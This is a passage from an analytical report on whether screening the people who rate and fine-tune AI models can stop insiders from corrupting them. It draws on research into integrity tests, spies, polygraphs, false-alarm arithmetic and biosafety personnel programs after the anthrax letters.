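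Sackett and colleagues also showed that psychologists had overstated the validity of many screening methods. About 80 percent of the studies test current employees, but researchers had applied a large statistical correction to them that suits only studies of applicants. A vendor that quotes the older figures is probably overpromising. In the revised ranking, methods that sample the job, such as work samples and tests of job knowledge, generally do better than measures of general traits. This supports trying out raters on sample tasks, though doing so checks their competence and has little to do with loyalty.

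Clinical assessment goes deeper, and the Defense Department once considered giving it to everyone who applied to work there. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts, eight of them clinical psychologists. That research links insider attacks to narcissism, psychopathy, a manipulative outlook, low agreeableness, and a tendency to anger and resentment. Baweja and colleagues call the evidence for a link "solid", but say that few studies have psychological data on insiders, that insiders were often assessed only after the attack, and that much of the research consists of single cases.

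They concluded that screening all applicants would be premature, because it would be expensive and people who want a job will misrepresent themselves. But all nine experts favoured screening more people than the department did at the time, starting with those whose posts carry the most risk. An AI laboratory following that advice would start with its fine-tuning staff and might never screen its raters.

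Baweja and colleagues suggest studying minor misconduct at work as a stand-in for serious harm, because it is common enough to measure. The integrity-test results cast doubt on this plan, since the tests had a validity of 0.39 for general misconduct but only 0.13 for theft. How well a test predicts absenteeism therefore tells us little about how well it would predict treason.

Applicants don't fill in their own criminal records, credit reports or references, which gives these sources a clear advantage over questionnaires. But the two probably overlap in whom they flag. Across six studies covering 4,261 applicants, Ones and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.77 between personality-based tests and evidence such as references and police reports. They consider those studies unrepresentative, but even a much weaker correlation would mean that adding a record check to a test identifies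 fewer new people than one might hope.

There is no well-established correlation between any of these records and espionage or sabotage. Shaw and Sellers report in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* that John Walker was arrested in 1955 for burgling a petrol station, and a judge let him choose between jail and enlisting. A stricter recruiter would have kept out one of the worst spies in American history, but also any other young men who took the same bargain and served honestly. In an early study of insiders who attacked critical computer systems, 30 percent had significant earlier violations, including arrests for violence or fraud, so a check for such violations would have cleared the other 70 percent.

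Credit reports are used to find people who need money, but money is a less common motive for spying than it used to be. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, found that money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28 percent of those who began from 1990 on, most of whom received no payment. Former employers have good reason to say little in a reference if they were glad to see the person go or fear a lawsuit.

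### Why spies are harder to predict than thieves

Herbig's study, the fourth in a series from the Defense Department's research centre, covers all 209 publicly known Americans who committed espionage or a closely related offence between 1947 and 2015 and met its criteria. Herbig says that number is too small for anything beyond descriptive statistics.

An employer cannot decide whom to reject from a description of spies alone, because it lacks a comparison group. Herbig reports that 91 percent of the 67 people who began spying from 1990 on were men, but also that men held about four times as many of the government and military jobs with access to secrets as women did. If 80 percent of the people who could have spied were men, being a man is very weak evidence that someone will spy.

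Nobody knows how common most other warning signs are among loyal employees. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted spies, 20 of whom had trouble with alcohol, and another in which 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before handing over secrets. These experiences included poor performance reviews, stressful surroundings and problems with colleagues. The share of loyal employees who have had similar experiences may be close to 92 percent.

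A proper study would test people at the start of their careers and follow them for decades. If one in 10,000 eventually spied, researchers would have to test half a million people to observe 50 spies. They would also have to withhold the scores from the people doing the hiring, because rejecting those who scored badly would remove the cases the study needed.

Prediction is even harder because people may form the intent to do harm years after they are screened. In Herbig's most recent group, 84 percent were at least 30 when they began spying, and half were 40 or older. Some may have been new to their jobs, but many had probably passed a check years before they thought of spying. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the Army, committed most of his espionage during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after the sudden death of his mother. An interview at hiring could not have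 taken these events into account. Linwei Ding likewise formed his plan to steal from Google three years after he joined.

A growing share of the recent spies held no security clearance when they began spying. This is a different sort of failure, because the clearance checks did not cover them. The Mercor account lead was in much the same position.

### The critical path

Since hardly anyone can predict the act, some researchers have tried to describe the way people arrive at it. The best-known account is the critical path, which Shaw and Sellers built from case reports and studies of insiders. It has four elements, which tend to come in this order:

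1. Predispositions that a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a rival group.
2. Stress, whether personal, professional or financial.
3. Worrying behaviour that others can see, such as quarrels, security violations or unreported travel.
4. A bad response from the organisation, which ignores the problem or handles it clumsily.

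Risk grows as these factors accumulate. Very few employees ever meet all four, and good management can still keep someone who does from causing harm. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw later added "crime scripts", the steps involved in carrying out the act, and credited practitioners with much of the model's development.

The fourth element is the most original because it puts part of the blame on the employer. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. They also cite a finding that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of the sabotage in a set of attacks on critical information systems. A program that removes people on suspicion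 could therefore provoke some of the sabotage it is meant to prevent. Closing a dismissed engineer's access the same day removes much of this danger, unless the engineer has already planted something in the training data.

The critical path is a plausible account of how betrayals happen, and it fits the ByteDance intern well if the reports of his resentment are right. But it has a serious weakness as a screening tool because it is descriptive rather than predictive, as the research centre's director acknowledges in his preface to Baweja and colleagues' report. Shaw and Sellers themselves say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to do harm.

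Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. In their account of Ana Montes, a defence analyst who spied for Cuba, the travel history that might have been a clue includes a student year in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her, and summers with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory. If travel to or emigration from a rival country counts as a predisposition, much of any AI laboratory's staff starts on the path before doing anything.

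### Watching people after they are hired

Monitoring avoids the hardest part of prediction. It only has to notice that something has changed, or that someone has already broken a rule.

Governments have been slow to take advantage of this. Paul Martin's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes that British rules allow ten years between formal reviews of one common clearance and seven for the highest. A record check covers nothing that happens after it. Martin would like continuous evaluation instead, but calls it largely aspirational. Even if it worked perfectly, it would detect only things that create a record, such as an arrest or a loan default, and not a new grievance against a manager.

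Colleagues can notice a grievance, and Martin thinks they are often the best or only detectors an organisation has. The field evidence is mixed. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80 percent of offenders had come to their employer's attention before they acted. But the behaviour counted in that figure included lateness and arguments, which are also common among harmless people.

In a study of insider attacks on computer systems in the financial sector, someone other than the insider had specific information about the plan in 31 percent of cases. In 64 percent of those cases that person was a coworker, so coworkers knew something specific in about one attack in five. Coworkers may not report what they know, because they worry about ruining a colleague's career or suffering for it themselves, and sometimes because they believe that management likes the person. The Marine at the Bangor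 submarine base talked of suicide for weeks and nobody reported it.

Monitoring software works best where the rule is clear. Martin says automated tools can be quite effective at catching obvious breaches, such as a user copying out sensitive data, but are less useful for anything that happens away from a computer. Looking for unusual behaviour in general is more ambitious. The US Army has a hub that uses machine learning to identify patterns of behaviour among its personnel, according to West Point (2021), but the Army's use of this method is poor evidence that it works. Because companies rarely share real logs, academic researchers often test such software on simulated employees, who misbehave in the ways their programmers imagined.

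The cases at AI companies are a better guide, though there are few of them. The alert about Ding's upload and the blocks on rented Outlier accounts came from systems that looked for specific prohibited acts.

This works fairly well for fine-tuning staff, since a laboratory can log who changed a dataset or a reward signal. It works badly for crowd raters, because a rater who wants to slant a model only has to choose answers dishonestly, and doesn't need to copy a file or open a forbidden folder.

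### No outcome to predict

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, remark that the people who fine-tune models are often poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Nobody has a validated measure for screening out people who would corrupt a model's values, and it is hard to see how anyone would develop one.

Validating a screening test means comparing people's scores with what they later did. Employers testing for theft can at least use a list of the thieves they caught. Validating a test for corrupt rating would require a list of dishonest raters, which nobody can compile as long as dishonest ratings pass for differences of taste.

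Part of the trouble is noise. If a test truly has a correlation of *r* with dishonesty, and the measure of dishonesty has reliability *q* (the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people), the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

*r* × √*q*

Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, because nine-tenths of the variation in "bad" ratings comes from taste, fatigue and ambiguous instructions. The observed correlation would then be about 0.09. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the link, a study would need about 870 raters, compared with about 85 if the measure were perfect.

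A vendor like Outlier could find 870 raters, so noise alone would not make screening unworkable. Bias is a more serious problem. The obvious measure of bad rating is how often someone disagrees with the majority, and a test tuned to predict that would get better at identifying people with unusual opinions. It might reach an excellent correlation and still be useless against a saboteur, who can agree with the majority on everything except the few subjects that matter to them. The vendor would also be removing honest dissenters as a security measure.

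A vendor could try to get a cleaner outcome to test screening against by secretly offering some raters a bribe to favour a product and recording who took it. This would at least measure a real dishonest act. It would reveal little about people with political motives, who might be offended by the money. Raters who learned of the test would also have good reason to distrust every later offer and perhaps the vendor.

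The data on expert contractors is less noisy for questions that have a right answer, but a project has too few experts in any one field, such as tax law, to validate a screening test. Engineers at AI labs leave better records, and everyone can agree that an engineer who bypasses code review, as someone at xAI did, has done something wrong. But the known cases are far too few to build a test on. The third premise is unproven for all these groups, and it may be close to untestable for crowd raters.

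### Deterrence, pressure and help

Defenders of screening can accept nearly all of this and still argue that screening is useful without predicting who will do harm. On this view, it discourages people who have something to hide, identifies those whom an outsider could pressure, and brings troubled employees to the attention of someone who can help.

Some indirect evidence supports deterrence. Fine, Horowitz and colleagues (2010) studied employees of a large international retailer and found that norms about security controls and engagement with work were both moderately related to how much misconduct people admitted. This is consistent with deterrence, but it comes from self-reports by people who already had the job, the kind of evidence that made integrity tests look better than they are. The study also concerns controls that staff encounter every day, and they may think much less about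 a background check that ended two years ago. The link with engagement suggests that an employer could get some of the same benefit by making the work more pleasant, which would be easy to do for many raters.

The leading motives in Herbig's recent group were money, divided loyalties, resentment and a wish to please someone. Coercion by outsiders was not among them, although it seems the natural target for checks on debts and family ties. Six in ten of the group had volunteered. Of those who were recruited, 40 percent were brought in by family or friends, a connection that a question about foreign contacts might sometimes uncover. A foreign service would gain little by pressuring a single crowd rater, so these checks make most sense for the few laboratory employees it would take the trouble to cultivate.

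Help is the most attractive of the three, and it fits the critical-path model, which implies that a timely intervention can stop someone at any stage. Herbig's data on triggers are incomplete, but they record an immediate financial crisis for 16 of the 209 and a personal or workplace conflict for another 16. An employer can ease such problems with a loan, leave or a change of manager.

But employees will admit to a problem only if they have someone to tell and believe they will get help rather than lose their jobs. A fine-tuning engineer has a manager and usually a health plan, whereas a crowd rater who falls into debt has only a help form, and the vendor can close the rater's account.

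## False alarms when bad actors are rare

Even if a data vendor had a test for dishonest raters that was much better than anything psychologists have produced, most of the people it flagged would be innocent, because nearly everyone who took it would be. The fourth premise of the argument for screening is that the number of innocent people it excludes is tolerable. That number depends on how good the test is, but the probability that a flagged person is dishonest depends even more on how rare bad actors are.

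### What a flag means

The base rate, *b*, is the share of a group who are bad actors before anyone takes the test. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of bad actors that the test flags, and specificity, *c*, is the share of innocent people that it clears. In a group of *N* people, the test flags *sbN* bad actors and (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)*N* innocent people. The share of flagged people who are in fact bad actors is the positive predictive value (PPV). The size of the group cancels out, leaving

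PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose 5 of 10,000 crowd raters want to corrupt the model, and a test for such raters has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The test flags 4 of the 5. It also flags a tenth of the 9,995 honest raters, or about 1,000 people, so only about 0.4 percent of those flagged are guilty.

If 100 privileged staff, such as fine-tuning engineers, take the same test and their base rate is 1 in 100, it flags on average 0.8 bad actors and 9.9 innocent people, so the PPV is about 7.5 percent. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a bad actor by *s*/(1 − *c*), which is 8 in both groups. The PPVs differ only because the privileged staff started from much higher odds.

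These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real base rates, but the conclusion about raters holds even if the inputs change a lot. If 50 of the 10,000 raters were bad actors instead of 5, about 96 percent of the flagged people would still be innocent. The assumed accuracy of the test is also generous. An integrity test with a correlation of 0.3, set to flag a tenth of the raters, would catch only about one of the five bad actors.

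### Adding a second test

The vendor could give a second test to everyone who fails the first and exclude only those who fail both. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, the averages are:

| Group and rule | Bad actors flagged | Innocent people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 raters, one test | 4 of 5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 raters, fail both tests | 3.2 of 5 | 100 | 3.1% |
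| 100 staff, one test | 0.8 of 1 | 9.9 | 7.5% |
| 100 staff, fail both tests | 0.64 of 1 | 1 | 39% |

The second test removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the share of bad actors who get through rises from 20 to 36 percent. Excluding people who fail either test would instead catch 4.8 of the 5 dishonest raters, along with about 1,900 honest ones.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which they may not. A man with an old fraud conviction may fail a criminal record check and then get a bad reference from the employer he defrauded, so both results come from the same event. If half of the honest raters who failed the first test also failed the second, 500 would still be flagged instead of 100, and the PPV would be about 0.6 percent. Two tests can also miss the same bad actors. If both examined only an account's owner, neither would catch someone else renting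 the account.

### The polygraph review

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the fullest official study of this problem. It reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the Energy Department, which was using them to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. A polygraph records a person's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating during questioning.

The review drew on 57 studies, nearly all of poor quality. All tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. The committee concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not trained to beat them. It expected screening to be less accurate because the questions are more general. Two honest employees may understand "Did you ever reveal classified information?" differently, while "Did you take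 the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying.

The committee then calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve in practice. The index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. An examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing, so the committee worked out two thresholds (the last column follows from its figures):

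| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

The more lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be correct 99.9 percent of the time. A screening tool that a vendor advertises by its overall accuracy may therefore be of little use.

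The committee found that the Energy Department faced an unacceptable choice when using the polygraph: it would either accuse too many loyal employees or miss too many serious threats. It judged the test too inaccurate for any federal agency to rely on when screening employees. It thought screening might deter some people and lead others to confess, but found no evidence that a real polygraph draws more confessions than a fake one that the subject believes is real. In its view, if agencies used the test at all, a failure should only lead to further investigation.

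The National Research Council worried as much about people who pass polygraph tests as about false alarms. Officials in several agencies treated those who passed as cleared, although passing adds little evidence of innocence when almost everyone tested is innocent anyway. The council estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests over 15 years of spying.

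### Later evidence and current use

Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) found that the quality of research had hardly changed and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) pooled 138 datasets in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* and concluded, more favourably, that the test can be accurate, although problems within the profession lower its accuracy in the field. One of the three worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

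This dispute matters less for screening than it might seem. Even if supporters are right that the test is 90 percent accurate for both liars and truth-tellers, it would flag 999 loyal employees along with 9 of the 10 spies in the committee's example, so more than 99 percent of those who failed would be innocent.

Experiments can hide the problem of false alarms because they usually include many guilty people. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, an examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones, so 88 percent of those who failed were guilty. With the same error rates and one guilty person in 1,000, less than 1 percent of those who failed would be guilty. In CREST's podcast debate *The Polygraph*, the psychologist Aldert Vrij complains that examiners quote accuracy figures of 80 to 90 percent from tests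 about specific incidents as if they applied to much vaguer questions. His opponent, the psychiatrist Don Grubin, mostly defends the polygraph for the information people disclose during the process. That is a serious argument for testing convicted sex offenders, many of whom have something relevant to disclose, but a weaker one for testing a workforce in which hardly anyone does.

The US government has partly followed the committee's advice. In a report for the Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Cumming (2007) writes that the department stopped screening people by polygraph without a specific cause in October 2006. According to Cumming, the change cut the number of employees covered by the program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

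Other agencies have since expanded their use of the test to find people who leak to the press. The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it was doing so (Michigan Public, 2025, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*). In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). A leak hunt is easier than general screening because a leak has definitely happened. But even if exactly one of the 50 was a leaker, the illustrative test from the rater example would flag about five innocent people, and each flag would have only a one-in-seven chance of being right.

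Automating the test may not help. Critics in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) argue that using AI to read voices and faces lacks scientific backing and will compound errors.

Private employers in the United States generally may not polygraph their staff. Before Congress restricted the practice in 1988, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered after wrongly failing a test, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The law still allows tests in some investigations of theft or sabotage, when the employer reasonably suspects someone who had access. This exception makes statistical sense. If one of five engineers with access to a reward signal must have altered it, the base rate is 20 percent, and a flag from the illustrative test would be right two times in three.

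### Who gets flagged

Background checks wrongly flag some honest people more often than others. People with foreign relatives, debts, old convictions or a history of mental illness are more likely to be flagged, and the same people tend to fail the next employer's check too. If a tenth of honest raters share a trait that the check treats as a warning, that tenth may account for nearly all of the false alarms.

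Having foreign relatives is at best weak evidence of disloyalty. Suppose 1 in 100 engineers at a laboratory is disloyal, and 60 percent of disloyal engineers have close family in a rival country, compared with 30 percent of loyal ones. Flagging everyone with such family would put nearly a third of the staff under suspicion, yet only about 1 in 50 of those flagged would be disloyal. For crowd raters, foreign relatives are almost meaningless as evidence, because vendors recruit on several continents and most raters' families would count as foreign in one country or another.

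Debt is common among people who take low-paid online work, and it may be why they took it. Later good conduct cannot change an old conviction. A check of medical records flags an engineer who got treatment for depression but clears one who needed treatment and never sought it. If staff know this, some will avoid doctors.

Polygraphs can also raise false alarms. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Vrij adds that an examiner who expects guilt can stress the questions in a way that makes the person more likely to fail. So if the examiner has already read about an engineer's Saudi relatives, the polygraph is not an independent second test.

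### What happens to them

The mildest consequence of a false alarm is delay. Jones's *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job* describes an official review of unresolved FBI polygraphs from 2014 to 2016. The cases took 357 days on average and up to 940. A year's delay would effectively rule out an expert contractor hired for a three-month project. FBI employees generally kept their access while their cases were open, contrary to the bureau's own rules, but applicants with the same result got no job offer.

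As a next step up, a laboratory could narrow a flagged engineer's access by moving them to work that does not touch training data, although colleagues will probably guess why. At one point the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraphs. The National Research Council notes that these officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, which devastated morale.

Some people lose their jobs. Jones found no federal rule that requires a private contractor to keep an employee who has lost the access needed for the job. Crowd raters have even less protection.

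A flag can also stay on a person's record after they leave the job, as a decertification from the Defense Department's nuclear program does. If data vendors shared lists of suspected saboteurs, one mistaken flag could keep an honest rater from working anywhere in the industry. *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that George Maschke, a former Army interrogator and reserve intelligence officer, failed a polygraph when he applied to the FBI and later founded a website opposing the test. An applicant who fails a polygraph has no obvious way to prove the result wrong.

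Real programs often avoid these harms by not acting on most of their flags. In fiscal 2002, the last year for which the Defense Department published such figures, it gave 8,512 security-screening polygraphs, and 267 needed follow-up. According to Jones, by the time of the report the department had cleared 247 of those people, 20 cases were still open, and nobody had lost access. This is humane, but it fits the committee's warning that a lenient program misses most spies.

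### When acting on a flag is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is a bad actor, *M* the harm that excluding a bad actor would prevent, and *F* the cost of excluding an innocent person. Excluding everyone the test flags does more good than harm, on average, if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *M*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

The right-hand side is the number of innocent people flagged for every bad actor. For the 10,000 raters it is about 250 after one test and 31 after two. For the 100 staff it is about 12 after one test and 1.5 after two.

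Suppose wrongly excluding a rater costs $5,000 in lost wages and vendor expenses. One round of testing would then be worthwhile only if each dishonest rater it removed would otherwise have done more than $1.25 million of damage. It is hard to believe that one rater among hundreds would do that much damage, or that removal would prevent it when the rater can return on a rented account. If wrongly excluding an engineer costs $500,000, the threshold rises to about $6.2 million, but a hidden bias in a widely used model could easily do more damage than that. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two roles would remain under quite different figures.

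For other roles, excluding an innocent person can make the model less safe. In the earlier example, the chance that all five red-teamers miss a fault is 17 percent, and wrongly removing one raises the chance that the whole team misses it to 24 percent. Removing an honest tax lawyer from a group of ten gives any dishonest one who remains a larger share of the tax ratings.

Corrupting an AI's values could be catastrophic, but that does not justify accepting any number of false alarms, because the same reasoning would rule out trusting people who pass the test. About one in 9,000 cleared raters is a bad actor, as is about one in 450 cleared engineers. If a miss were more than about 9,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the vendor should not trust even the raters who passed. For engineers, the threshold is about 450 times. Above these thresholds, the company needs to change the job so that nobody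 can do the damage alone.

Whether a flag is worth acting on also depends on what the company does in response. Having a second person repeat a flagged rater's work might cost $50, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about $12,500 of harm per bad actor. A flag that is far too weak to justify dismissing a rater can therefore still justify checking their work.

The National Research Council advised against settling polygraph policy with this kind of arithmetic, because nobody can estimate many of the losses or agree on a common scale for them. That objection is fair for close calls, but the rater case is not close. The fourth premise fails for crowd raters if a flag means exclusion, but it is defensible for fine-tuning staff if a flag leads to an inquiry instead of a dismissal.

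### Appeals

An appeal works like a second test in which the person can supply information the first one lacked, such as the hospital bill behind a debt. If appeals cleared 90 percent of innocent people and mistakenly cleared 20 percent of guilty ones, they would cut the number of wrongly excluded raters from 1,000 to 100, but only if everyone appealed. If half gave up and looked for other work, about 550 would remain excluded. A low-paid rater has little reason to spend days on a form, so reviewing every exclusion automatically would help more people than reviewing only on request.

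American security rules, as Jones describes them, include some useful safeguards. An adjudicator cannot find someone ineligible for secret work based on polygraph charts alone. If a Defense Department screening result raises a serious question, the person must get a chance to take another examination, and can appeal a denial of access within 30 days. Someone denied a clearance can bring a lawyer, at their own expense, and go before a panel of at least three people.

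The protections for people who are flagged have large gaps, however. The department can deny access to someone who cannot complete the polygraph successfully, even if they admit to nothing, and it need not show them the written finding behind a temporary suspension. The clearance rules also resolve doubts in favour of national security, as the Energy Department's nuclear program does. When more than 90 percent of flagged people are innocent, it is mostly innocent people who must prove that they have no secret plan.

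AI companies could handle flags better at fairly low cost by telling people why they were flagged, having someone other than the original decision-maker review the flag, and setting a deadline. Vendors have a reason to keep their methods secret, since a detailed explanation would teach the man with 40 blocked accounts how to avoid detection next time. But telling a rater that the name on the account did not match the face on the camera reveals little, and an honest rater can respond to it. A laboratory can also keep paying a flagged engineer during the inquiry and delete the flag from the engineer's file if nothing comes of it.

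## How biology laboratories answered the same question

The closest precedent for screening the people who shape AI values comes from biology. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to New York and Washington, and five people died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory since 1980. The government then had to decide whether civilian scientists who handle dangerous pathogens needed a reliability program like the ones for people who work with nuclear weapons.

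### The case against Bruce Ivins

Ivins killed himself in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how they eliminated him as a suspect, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. When the department closed the case in 2010, it said Ivins had acted alone.

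The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. Spores in the letters resembled those in a flask Ivins looked after, and the FBI inferred that he had grown the mailed spores from it. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a review committee found that the similarities fitted this account but the FBI had not fully explored alternatives, such as the same mutations arising independently. The committee's chair said the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", The Washington Times (2011) reported. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt. Many other people had access to anthrax before the attacks, according to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*.

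Whether or not Ivins was guilty, his case exposed serious faults in the Army's screening. CBS News' *Panel* described the findings of a court-ordered panel, mostly of psychiatrists, that studied his records. Ivins had left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. But he had signed waivers allowing access to his medical records, and on other forms he had named a psychiatrist to whom he had revealed a dangerous side about a year before the Army hired him. No background investigator interviewed her or read her files. Many colleagues watched him deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory, where he once arrived with a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it.

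The panel concluded that his history should have disqualified him from the clearance he needed to work with anthrax. But the panel already knew what he was accused of, which makes any file look worse. As with any rare danger, excluding everyone with a similar file would mostly remove harmless people. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that the panel's members did not believe a bioterrorist profile exists. A safer lesson is that investigators should read the records they already have permission to read.

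### The check already in force

Soon after the attacks, Congress had tightened the rules with laws in 2001 and 2002 that restrict who may work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers severe threats to people, animals or plants. Anyone who wants unescorted access must pass the FBI's Security Risk Assessment. According to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drugs and mental health, and the FBI searches criminal, terrorist and immigration databases. A serious conviction, current illegal drug use or a dishonourable discharge disqualifies an applicant. So does citizenship of a country that sponsors terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident.

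In 2009 an approval lasted five years, but the FBI received an automatic notice if an approved person was arrested, and it had begun rechecking everyone about every six months.

Ivins presumably passed this check, since he kept his access to anthrax until November 2007, when the FBI raided his house. The check bars people whom a court has found mentally incompetent or committed to an institution, but not people who have only seen a psychiatrist.

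The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports that the government rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 percent. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. Appeals could correct only factual errors, so the government had presumably got its facts wrong about more than a tenth of the people it rejected.

### The board's advice against a national program

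The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. Its voting members in 2009 were mostly life scientists, but also included a retired general, a retired admiral and a former judge. For its report that year, the board examined reliability programs at the Defense and Energy departments, the National Institutes of Health, a private research company and a high-containment university laboratory in Texas.

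The board first described the kind of person a laboratory would want, someone with no felony convictions, terrorist ties or record of misconduct, who is emotionally stable, takes security rules seriously and would be hard to coerce. Then it looked for ways to test for these qualities. A database can show a conviction, but the board found no objective way to measure how easily someone could be coerced. A scientist with large debts and many foreign contacts might or might not give in to pressure. The board also doubted that people with all these qualities would be less likely to misuse a pathogen, and measuring the qualities better would not resolve that doubt.

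Psychological testing caused the most argument. The board accepted that a battery of tests often detects major mental illness, but it thought that spotting someone with malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible.

The board concluded that a formal national program was unnecessary "at this time", though any laboratory could still set up its own. It found too little evidence that the extra checks worked to justify their burden on universities. It also feared that talented young scientists, who could choose many other fields, would avoid working with select agents, and that some research would move abroad. The country might then develop fewer vaccines and treatments, and the program could do more harm than the insiders it was supposed to stop.

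The argument about evidence is the strongest of these, and it is consistent with the research on integrity tests and polygraphs. The argument about lost scientists was a forecast, and the board's members often worked in the kind of laboratory that would bear the burden. The board also took the low failure rate on the FBI check as a sign that universities were already screening people well. The National Research Council pointed out that the low rate could also mean the check was too lax, because nobody knows how many dangerous people apply.

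The board proposed some changes to the FBI check rather than a national program. One was to add suspected domestic terrorism to the grounds for refusal. It also wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or divide it by level of danger. Above all, it wanted a "culture of responsibility", in which supervisors know their staff, colleagues report worrying behaviour, and anyone who is ill or distressed can step back from dangerous work without penalty.

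The evidence for this culture was weaker than the evidence the board demanded for psychological tests. Many of the people the board consulted called the culture the best defence, but nobody had measured its effect. Ivins's colleagues knew him well and still kept quiet. The board could not consider that because nobody had briefed it on how his screening went wrong.

### The National Academies on watching and helping

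The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in the same year, reasoning from the rarity of bad actors as it had in its polygraph review. It added that an employer with many qualified applicants can turn away a good one and still fill the job, but a laboratory may find nobody else who can do a senior researcher's work. The rejected scientist also stays in a small research community, possibly with a grudge.

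The council found little reason to think that personality tests would identify terrorists, since studies of jailed terrorists have found mental illness no more common among them than in the general population. It also warned that tests can make employers complacent. For example, a shop that adopts an integrity test and then removes its cameras could end up with more theft.

It recommended keeping the FBI check but letting people explain the circumstances of an offence on appeal, so that an old conviction would no longer automatically exclude someone for life. Its main advice was to watch and support people after they start work. It cited research suggesting that attackers rarely act on impulse and often give signs beforehand, which untrained colleagues tend to miss. Much of this research, like the studies of spies, lacks a comparison group.

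Colleagues will report a problem only if they trust what happens next. The council cited, among other examples, an airline pilots' union with a committee of trained volunteers who handle concerns that a pilot is too stressed to fly. The committee is independent of management and keeps no written records. An engineer at an AI laboratory might report a colleague's drinking to a group like this rather than to the security office. But the council recognised that such arrangements become harder to run as the behaviour gets closer to a crime. A group without records would also be a poor place to report suspected sabotage.

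### The 2011 guidance

The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity how laboratories could build the culture the board had recommended. The board responded with *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011). It still advised against routine psychological assessment, although the Ivins panel had by then published its findings and the board had heard from one of the panel's representatives.

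Much of the guidance is ordinary good management. An employer should talk to a candidate's current supervisor instead of relying on letters, and ask specifically about reliability. It should also run its own criminal check, because the FBI's may miss minor offences. A review committee should assess each project's risks before it starts, including how someone could misuse the results. A researcher who has slept badly because of a sick child should be able to withdraw temporarily and confidentially.

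On the checks that nuclear programs use, the two bodies differed only a little:

| Check | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological tests | Not recommended | No test can reliably find a future terrorist |
| Drug tests | Not recommended | Worth considering for the most dangerous agents |
| Credit checks | Not recommended | Too hard to interpret at hiring, but sudden wealth deserves attention later |
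| Polygraphs | Not recommended | Too inaccurate to rely on |

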